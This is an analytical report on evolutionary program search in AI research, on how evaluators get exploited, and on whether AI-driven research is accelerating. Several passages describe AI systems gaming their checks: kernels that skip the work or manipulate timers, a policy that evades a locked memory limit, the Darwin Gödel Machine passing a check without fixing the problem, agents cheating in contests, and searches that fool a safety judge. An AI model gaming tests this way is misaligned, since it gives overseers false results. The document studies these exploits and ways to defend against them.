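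An outside user then examined the published kernels and found another exploit. A flaw in how the evaluator handled memory let some kernels avoid the correctness check (Import AI, 2025). Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this kind, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads its "output" from previously used memory. Sakana AI confirmed the problem, said the system had found other exploits too, and apologised. The company had already made the evaluator stricter, and it promised a revised paper. Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana AI's statement.

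The company's later work shows how much a flawed benchmark can inflate results. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new version of the system got an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the more than 80 tasks with known flaws lowered the average to 1.49.

Some of the excluded speedups are hard to classify. One task multiplies a *diagonal matrix*, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by a second matrix. The PyTorch version does the full multiplication, including the zeros. The evolved kernel multiplies each row of the second matrix by a single number and runs 51 times as fast. The kernel is correct and saves time for anyone who uses the slow version. But the speedup is weak evidence of skill at writing GPU code, because a programmer could avoid most of the waste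 with a small change in PyTorch.

Another task ends with softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so its share is always 1. The evolved kernel just outputs 1 and is 124 times as fast. It is correct for every input of this form. The task was badly designed, because its answer doesn't depend on its input. Both kernels are legitimate programs, but it would be misleading to cite them as evidence of a 51-fold or 124-fold advance.

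Lange and colleagues also found ordinary overfitting. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes the search had not used, while kernels for a more complex image-recognition block kept their advantage.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still had to filter out the faulty kernels before comparing a new system with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, a reviewing procedure checked the fastest kernel first. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the procedure rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

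### What each remedy can catch

The most basic remedy is to validate a program's inputs and outputs. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check the submitted coordinates directly, and Oved and colleagues found no exploit among the winners of 120 runs on either task. Similarly, the Cloudcast simulator would have avoided its fault by using its own copy of the prices. Beck and colleagues added such checks after they saw exploits on the problem of sums and differences of sets. Their evaluator now accepts only distinct whole numbers small enough to add without overflow, and it computes the score itself.

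Validation covers only the failures that its designer thought of. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for deciding which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Two rules scored well by keeping everything, because the evaluator did not check the memory limit. The researchers then added that check. They also had to discard the top program from another search because it had evaded the limit by changing code that was supposed to be locked. The prompt did not specify which code the model could edit.

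*Hidden evaluations* keep the test cases away from the program and the model. Peng and colleagues also restrict the error messages that return to the agent, because a program could otherwise print the hidden data and then crash. They tested the final programs on further cases withheld from every method. But their system doesn't isolate programs at the operating-system level, so it relies mainly on the framework's rules to protect the hidden data.

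Hiding the tests works well against overfitting but does nothing against an exploit that works on every test, such as a scheduler that always leaves out most transactions. It can also conflict with the search, which may need information from the tests. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a model that improves a harness is allowed to see the expected answers because it needs them to diagnose failures, and some tasks require web access. The answers can then leak into the harness, or the model can look them up online. Simple pattern matching did not detect this reliably, so a second model read the full record of every run, and the researchers set the affected scores to zero.

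*Independent re-execution* means running the program again in a clean environment, preferably with a separately written evaluator. It catches scores that came from luck or from results left over in memory, and scores that the program misreported. If both evaluators rely on the same false data, as on Cloudcast, the second run repeats the error.

*Formal verification* replaces test cases with a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification for every permitted input. This rules out overfitting to the tests, but the specification can still contain a loophole. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers from the input. Proofs are better suited to correctness than to speed, which depends on hardware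 and usually requires measurement.

Reviewers can notice faults that nobody wrote a check for. An outside reader exposed the fault in the Sakana AI kernels. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an experiment in which the self-modifying agent got a perfect score on a check without fixing the behaviour the check was meant to measure. The developers discovered this from the stored history of changes. Reviewers can also ask whether a result is physically possible. If a task requires reading 3 gigabytes and the GPU can read 3 terabytes per second, a kernel that does the whole task needs at least a millisecond.

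People can't read thousands of programs, so some systems use language models as reviewers. In Vesper, the system from *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a second agent reads every program that passes evaluation, and those it flags cannot become parents. This stops a detected exploit from spreading, whereas an audit after the run only corrects the final score. But the reviewer has to be very accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs are exploits, and the reviewer correctly judges 90% of the exploits and 90% of the legitimate programs. It flags 9 exploits and 99 legitimate programs, and those 99 may include the most surprising discoveries. It also misses one exploit, whose descendants can still fill the archive. Reviewing only programs that would become the new best reduces false alarms, but not the chance of missing an exploit.

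The measured accuracy of verifiers is often below 90%. The three model-based verifiers in the kernel study by Lange and colleagues judged 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, and they looked for ordinary errors, not exploits. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, prompting agents to criticise their own work reduced reward hacking by 17 to 19 points in some KernelBench settings, had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and increased reward hacking in other settings. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied GPU contests in which the evaluator's code is public. Agents manipulated the timer and obtained physically impossible scores. Baslak and colleagues describe detecting such kernels as an unsolved problem that earlier contests had exposed, and they built a protective layer that now runs in live contests.

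Some evidence suggests that selection can also reduce reward hacking. AIDE² selected agents on hidden grades, and their rate of reward hacking fell on GPU tasks that were not used in the selection. Hidden grades may favour agents that test their work honestly, although Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the drop.

### Tasks without a reliable evaluator

All these remedies depend on someone being able to recognise a good result by examining it closely. *Research taste*, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is much harder to assess this way. The value of a research direction may become clear only after years, and quick substitutes such as reviewers' scores or citations also reward fashionable topics and confident writing.

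One could train a model to predict expert judgements and use it as the evaluator. Whether this works depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the top-scoring proposal's lead over the mean score then reflects better quality, so a larger search still finds better ideas. But if a few proposals can trigger errors far larger than any real difference in quality, a larger search mostly finds those proposals. The schedule with three transactions triggered an error of this kind. A learned evaluator probably has many such errors, and nobody can list them in advance.

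*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in 2024 Samvelyan and colleagues tested a language model's safety by using evolutionary search to look for prompts that made it respond unsafely. A second model scored how unsafe each response was. The search found real failures, but it also found prompts that led the second model to rate safe responses as unsafe, and favoured them. The researchers replaced the scores with a judge that compares two responses, which proved harder to exploit.

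That search had an easier goal than showing that a system is safe, because a person can read a response and confirm that it is unsafe, while passing any number of tests doesn't rule out a failure in an untested situation. A search that rewards passing safety tests can produce either a safer system or one whose failures the tests miss, and both get the same score. Developers can keep some tests out of the search and use them only for a final check. But if they change the system in response to that check and run it again, the check becomes part of the search too.

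## What evolutionary search contributes to AI research today

Evolutionary search needs an evaluator that can score proposals automatically, is affordable to run hundreds of times, and gives its best scores to proposals that really are good. In AI research, making a GPU kernel faster comes close to meeting all three conditions, while choosing a research question meets none.

### Research tasks and their evaluators

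The table divides AI research into seven kinds of work. The times are rough, since they depend on the size of the system.

| Task | What an evaluator can measure | Time per score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Correct output and running time | Seconds to minutes | Skipped work, manipulated timers |
| Chip circuits | Whether a new circuit computes the same function, with estimates of its size and power use | Minutes to hours | Behaviour of the manufactured chip |
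| Scheduling | Performance on recorded workloads in a simulator | Seconds to hours | Differences between the simulator and the real system |
| Training recipes | How well a model trained this way predicts new text | Hours for a small model, weeks or more for a large one | Changes that help only small models |
| Architectures | The same, plus speed and memory use | The same | The same |
| Experiments | Whether the code runs | Minutes to days | Whether the result answers the question |
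| Choice of questions | Nothing reliable | Possibly years | Most of what matters |

Compute is the main obstacle to searching for better training recipes and architectures. A search can train a small model for an hour to score each of 150 proposals, but scoring them all at full scale would take 150 complete training runs. Researchers therefore search with small models and then test the winner on a larger one. More compute would not help much in searching for experiments and research questions, because nobody knows how to compute a trustworthy score for them.

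### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres and chips

By May 2025, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found had run in Google's data centres for over a year. It helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines. If a machine's memory is full while half its processors are idle, no further job fits, so those processors go to waste. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This figure is stronger evidence than a simulator score because it comes from production use. But Google's machines also serve search results and videos, so only part of the recovered capacity can have gone to AI research.

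AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The matrices are too large for a chip's fast memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles and multiplies those. If the matrices have 4,096 rows and columns and the tiles are 64 wide, the chip loads every number from slower memory 64 times. Tiles 128 wide halve this to 32, but tiles that are too wide don't fit in the fast memory. AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide the matrices, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

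These two figures imply a limit on how much time a faster kernel could save. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 23% more work per second, it needs about 19% less time. Since this cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast version could have saved only that 5%. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive savings of 1%. The saving in labour may matter more, because the search replaced weeks of expert work on a kernel with days of automated experiments.

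In 2025, AlphaEvolve also achieved a speedup of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a widely used routine for the step in which a language model relates each token to others in the text. Novikov and colleagues describe the computing savings as still to come. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google checked that the new circuit still worked correctly and included it in the design of an upcoming TPU, its own type of AI chip, but gave no figure for the benefit.

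A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs and listed further results:

| Work | Reported result | Whose result |
|---|---|---|
| TPU circuit | Part of the next generation of chips; no figure | Google |
| Cache replacement (which data to drop from fast memory) | More efficient rules in two days instead of months | Google |
| Spanner, Google's distributed database | 20% less writing to storage for the same requests | Google |
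| Compiler optimisation | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | Google |
| A large language-type model at Klarna, a payments company | Training speed doubled, with better quality | Klarna, published by Google |
| Molecular models at Schrödinger, a chemistry software company | Training and use about 4 times as fast | Schrödinger, published by Google |

Klarna's doubling is far larger than Gemini's 1%, but the two probably started from very different levels. Specialists had presumably tuned Gemini's training code for years, while an ordinary company's code may contain large inefficiencies that a good engineer could also have removed. The list also includes work on neural-network building blocks and on safety measures for leading models, but it gives no results for either. It also leaves out the number of failed searches, so readers can't tell from it how often the method works.

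All the 2025 figures, and the 2026 figures for Google's own systems, come from Google. Researchers outside the company had no access to AlphaEvolve when it appeared, as Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted. It has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Customers can test it on their own problems, but they can't check what it saves in Google's data centres. Google has good reason to measure its computing costs carefully, but also a commercial interest in publishing the successes.

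### Balancing the load between experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but only if the router uses the experts fairly evenly. An expert that receives no tokens learns nothing, and a GPU that holds an overused expert makes the other GPUs wait. Researchers have used evolutionary search to look for ways to balance the load both during training, where scoring each candidate requires training a model, and after training, where a simulator can score the candidates.

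During training, developers usually add a penalty such as

N × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With 64 experts and perfectly even use, the penalty is 1. If one expert gets everything, it is 64. But if one expert gets nothing and the other 63 share the tokens evenly, the penalty is only 64/63, or about 1.016, so there is little pressure to revive the idle expert. ShinkaEvolve kept the standard formula and added a second penalty for experts whose share falls below a small threshold.

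Lange and colleagues limited the search to 30 generations because every proposal required a training run. They then trained a larger model with the new penalty and report that it did better than with the standard one. This test matters more than the search score because it checks whether the gain holds in a larger model. Leading models are much larger than that, so the experiment doesn't establish that the penalty would help them.

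After training, which experts are busiest depends on users' requests, so the software that runs the model makes extra copies of busy experts and redistributes them among the GPUs. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to speed up this rebalancing. The starting program, published by DeepSeek, sorts the experts by load, then loops through them and assigns each to the least busy GPU with room for it. This balances the load well, but the loop is slow.

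A faster method assigns the sorted experts to GPUs in a zigzag, which lets the computer work out all the positions at once instead of looping over the experts. For example, if eight experts with loads from 8 down to 1 are split among four GPUs, the first four experts go to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four go to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each GPU then has a total load of 9 (8 + 1, 7 + 2, 6 + 3 and 5 + 4). Real loads rarely balance this evenly.

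An unnamed leading AI lab had already written private code that used this pattern. Cheng and colleagues report that the evolved program was 5 times as fast as the lab's code with similar balance, although a summary table in the same paper gives a factor of 2. In December 2025 they published a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with these times:

| Program | Time to rebalance |
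|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published code | 693 ms |
| The lab's private code | 19.5 ms |
| Best evolved program | 1.51 ms |

The evolved program is about 13 times as fast as the lab's code and 459 times as fast as its own starting point. The case study credits ShinkaEvolve with this program, while the paper's introduction credits OpenEvolve. The speedup seems to come from one good run. Averaged over three runs, ShinkaEvolve scored slightly below the lab's code on the paper's benchmark for this task, with both language models tested.

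The search mostly rediscovered the zigzag and learned to use it in several stages of the procedure, which is still useful to anyone without access to the lab's code. In another run, GEPA decided how many copies each expert should get with Hamilton's method, a rule for dividing seats in a parliament. Suppose ten copies are divided among three experts with 47%, 33% and 20% of the load. Their exact shares are 4.7, 3.3 and 2.0 copies. Each expert first gets the whole number in its share, which accounts for nine copies, and the tenth goes to the first expert because it has the largest remainder. Cheng and colleagues see such borrowing from other fields as an advantage of language models over specialists.

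The new code speeds up a whole AI system by much less than a factor of 13. It saves 18 milliseconds each time the software rebalances the experts. If rebalancing pauses the model, this saves 1.8% of the model's time when it happens once a second and 0.03% when it happens once a minute.

### How much of a research project a search can automate

Expert placement is one of ten tasks in the follow-up paper, which compares OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, each run with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro. Each of the six combinations had three runs of 100 iterations, and most searches took a few hours and cost less than several tens of dollars. On eight of the ten tasks, the combination with the best average score beat the human design, although picking the best of six for each task somewhat favours the search. The searches found, for example, cheaper ways to place language models on GPUs around the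 world and a faster way to reorder database tables so that a model can reuse earlier computation.

The two failures were on Cloudcast, where no combination matched the published algorithm's cost, and on the task of improving a multi-agent system. The summary lists a 7% gain on the second task, but even the best average, 0.333, was below the human design's 0.380, so that gain may come from one lucky run. The first paper reports another failure, more relevant to model design. A search for a better way to compress a model's weights produced files of similar size, but the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 14.2% worse. A search for a *sparse attention* method, which lets a model skip some of the earlier text, did better, improving error and the amount of text used by an average of 7%.

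Cheng and colleagues argue that computer systems suit this method because their evaluators are reliable. They write that it is easy, for example, to check whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. But such a check works only if someone includes it in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues found evaluator exploits on three of these ten tasks: transaction scheduling, Cloudcast and PRISM.

The evaluator also limits how much time a search can save. In a survey of 31 doctoral students in computer systems, designing algorithms took up 21.5% of their research time and evaluating them 20.1%. The rest went to work such as formulating the problem, building the test framework and writing the paper. If a search reduced the time for design and evaluation to zero, a project would still take 58.4% as long, so research would be about 1.7 times as fast.

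Cheng and colleagues assume that the search leaves the other stages unchanged. That seems optimistic, because a test framework that was good enough for comparing a few human designs may not be reliable when a search selects among thousands of programs by score. Their cost figures also exclude the hours or days that researchers spent on prompts and evaluators. However, cheap searches could let researchers try problems that previously weren't worth weeks of design work, a benefit the survey can't measure.

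### What Google DeepMind means by self-improvement

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. The company had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains AI self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors, which is broader than a program rewriting itself. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds choosing settings and generating training data. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, and said that people would continue to oversee it. The agents still have some independence,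 as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that they control part of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models.

By this definition, a coding agent that fixes a bug in Gemini's training software and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel both contribute to recursive self-improvement. The statement is therefore weak evidence about evolutionary search in particular. It also does not show how much of Gemini's progress came from AI assistance rather than from more computing power, better data or human researchers' ideas.

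METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate this overall effect at a different company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research and development probably explains most of the increase.

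Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is roughly right, gains like AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time are far too small to explain the acceleration, and general agents that write code, run experiments and analyse the results are a more likely cause.

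### Coding ability and research judgement

METR also measures directly what such agents can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models attempt tasks rated by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

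A model that succeeds at a task half the time is much more useful when a reliable evaluator can check its attempts. If it makes five independent attempts, at least one succeeds 97% of the time, and the evaluator can identify it. Without an evaluator, someone has to inspect all five. Evolutionary search therefore adds most on tasks with reliable evaluators, where models are already strong.

METR's update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though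 that bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own researchers. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more checkable ones.

A researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded this trial into a collection of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to find the relevant context and use tools, and graders hold their work to the standards Epoch expects of humans. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

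In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The tasks come from one organisation and include work that has little to do with training AI systems, so the averages don't measure how much AI research a model could automate.

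On Epoch's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. An evolutionary search could in principle correct the reliance on first attempts, since it keeps producing new versions. But it would need a way to score research plans, and the models also preferred their own output to better human work. A search that used such a model as its evaluator could discard the better plans. Epoch avoided this bias by grading the work by hand, but a search with 150 proposals would need people to grade all 150.

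## The argument that AI-designed AI speeds up AI progress

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before leaves open what happens next. Better models might raise the pace again, and then again, or the company might simply continue at its new speed. The argument for the first outcome has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems improve some of the inputs to AI research, such as code, algorithms and ideas for experiments.
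2. These improvements make the next round of research more productive.
3. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but not fast enough to cancel the gain in productivity.
4. No other input, such as computing power for experiments, holds the process back.
5. Therefore AI progress accelerates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term *software-driven intelligence explosion* for the version of this that would happen with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. Most of the literature examines this version because software can improve within weeks, while new chip factories take years to build.

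### One-off, steady and accelerating gains

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index of capability. AI assistance might add 2 points once, with later gains returning to 10 a year. It might permanently raise the annual gain to 20. Or it might make the first year's gain 12 points and each later gain 20% larger than the one before, because better models do better research.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total after 3 years | Total after 7 years |
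|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| One-off speed-up | 12 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Steady speed-up | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Acceleration | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 43.7 | 155 |

The argument predicts the last row. After one year, it is indistinguishable from a one-off speed-up, and it trails the steady speed-up until the seventh year. Evidence of acceleration therefore has to include gains that keep growing, not just one large gain.

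AlphaEvolve's faster training kernel is close to a one-off speed-up, because it lets Google do slightly more training on the same hardware but doesn't make the next such kernel easier to find. METR's doubling could be a steady speed-up or the start of an acceleration.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Few people dispute that AI improves some inputs to AI research, but they disagree about how much. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The team examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes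 other companies' models.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, has since offered a different explanation. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models show a similar break in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Each company would then have had a single doubling, with roughly steady progress before and after it.

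METR's estimate partly allows for this, since its researchers think factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. They are also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But that doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a new training method can speed up progress without using more compute. OpenAI's earlier break shows that a company's pace can double without much help from AI agents. A second doubling at Anthropic, with no comparable change in training methods, would be much better evidence for the first premise.

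Better data on how much AI research is done by AI would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report this share for their own research and development, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's figures. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks people still do.

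### Amdahl's law and the work that remains

An improvement to one part of a process may do little for the whole. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering, gives the exact limit. If a part takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process saves

f × (1 − 1/s)

of its time. For AlphaEvolve's kernel in Gemini's training, f is about 0.053 and s is 1.23, which gives the 1% saving, and even an infinite s would save only about 5%. Repeating the improvement brings less each time. Three successive speedups of 1.23 times would save 1.00%, 0.81% and 0.66% of the original training time, because the kernel makes up less and less of what remains.

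The same limit applies to research. If AI does half the work of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes half as long. A better AI can't shorten the project further unless it takes over some of the remaining work. This is a serious objection to the second premise, because an AI system could get much better at the tasks it already does and barely speed up the next round of research.

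The reply is that the division of work changes. Researchers whose old tasks are now automatic can move to the remaining ones, and AI can take over more of those as it improves. Tasks can also partly replace one another. For example, a more careful analysis may make some experiments unnecessary. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of research tasks and there is an unlimited supply of AI labour, research output can rise to at most

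(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what people would produce alone. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks cannot replace one another at all, and an AI that does 90% of tasks raises output at most tenfold, as Amdahl's law implies. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is 366. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, it is over 700,000, which is hard to believe of a process in which people still do a tenth of the tasks. The reply to Amdahl's law is sound in principle, but its size depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

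The speedup also depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time. On METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Three doublings would leave less than 7% of that work to people. At the rate Tadepalli uses, one doubling every 131 days, this would take about 13 months.

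This calculation assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, but evidence from Epoch AI suggests otherwise. Models with horizons of many hours still fell short of the standard for an employee on every task that Epoch AI's staff tried to hand over. If the remaining work consists mostly of judging ideas and results, where evaluators are unreliable, longer horizons may reduce it by much less than 60% at a time. Tadepalli also attributes only 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power, so horizons would grow more slowly on fixed hardware.

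### Diminishing returns and the growth model

Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down. The field has already used up some easy one-time gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

Economists describe this with a growth model in which

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is greater than 0, which means that each further percentage gain gets harder as technology advances.

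If people do all the research and their number stays the same, R is constant and the growth rate falls. If AI does it on a fixed stock of computers, R rises as AI improves. Suppose that it rises in proportion to A^η. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate = (dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(λη − β).

The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λη is greater than β, or equivalently if the *returns parameter*

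r = λη / β

is greater than 1. Roughly speaking, r is the number of times that AI's research output per unit of compute doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

To see how r matters, suppose there is no duplication (λ = 1) and the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. The second doubling takes twice as much work as the first, and the third takes four times as much. But after each doubling, AI does research 2^r times as fast as before. For simplicity, the table assumes that the new AI starts work only when a doubling is complete.

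| Returns parameter r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | AI's research speed after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 2.8 times the original |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8 times |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 23 times |

With r = 0.5, AI improves itself in every round, but each round takes longer than the last, so self-improvement alone is not enough to accelerate progress. With r = 1, AI's speed doubles every year indefinitely, which is exponential growth. With r = 1.5, the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 41 months. This can't happen, because a fixed set of computers can do only a limited amount of computation in a given time. At some point r would have to fall below 1, but the model doesn't predict when.

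The returns parameter became central to this debate through a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research organisation Forethought. They assumed that AI had already automated AI research completely and asked whether progress would then speed up on fixed hardware. Tadepalli compares their estimate with later and earlier ones:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
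|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson's comparison of progress and research inputs | – | 1–4 |
| Computer vision, with Forethought's method | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of AI systems, Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which favours the third premise. But most of the ranges also include values below 1, so diminishing returns could still make that premise false.

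Tadepalli's own figure for r is a ratio of two growth rates. The amount of research that AI can do with the same compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so small changes to either number would move r across the threshold. Using only the estimate that Tadepalli considers most relevant, which is based on how much less compute models need to reach a given score on a science test, would give 1.36. But the calculation counts only staff as an input. If these companies' compute for experiments grew faster than their staff, and the experiments contributed to the gains, then total research inputs also grew faster than staff. With input growth of 1.2 instead of 0.86, r would fall to 0.77.

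Even if 1.07 is correct, progress would accelerate very gradually. The three rounds in the example would take 12, 11.4 and 10.9 months, and it would take about 14 more rounds to get down to six months per round. This meets the formal definition of an explosion, but for many years it would look almost the same as steady growth.

Tadepalli's model adds a second condition, that AI must also take over human tasks fast enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. The returns parameter for this condition has a central estimate of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion requires both this parameter and the one for the first condition to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past rather than current AI development.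 The result depends heavily on efficiency growth. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Efficiency growth is also the input on which published estimates disagree most, by about a factor of ten.

### Whether labour can replace compute for experiments

Tadepalli's simulations count the compute that runs AI researchers but leave out the compute that runs their experiments, which many sceptics consider the main bottleneck. An AI system could propose a thousand new training methods in a day, but a company with enough chips to test ten of them would still learn only about ten. Others reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully, design them better and learn more from small ones.

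Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this dispute into a question about one number. They combine research compute K and labour L, human or AI, into an effective research input

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity σ now measures how easily labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, the two are *substitutes*, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarcer one limits the result. The table shows what happens when labour grows but compute stays at 1, with equal weights for both.

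| Elasticity | Labour = 1 | Labour = 100 | Labour = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 (borderline case) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1 | 30 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could at most double the research input. Progress on fixed hardware could then accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that progress would also have accelerated indefinitely with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. With an elasticity above 1, the outcome depends on diminishing returns, as in the previous model.

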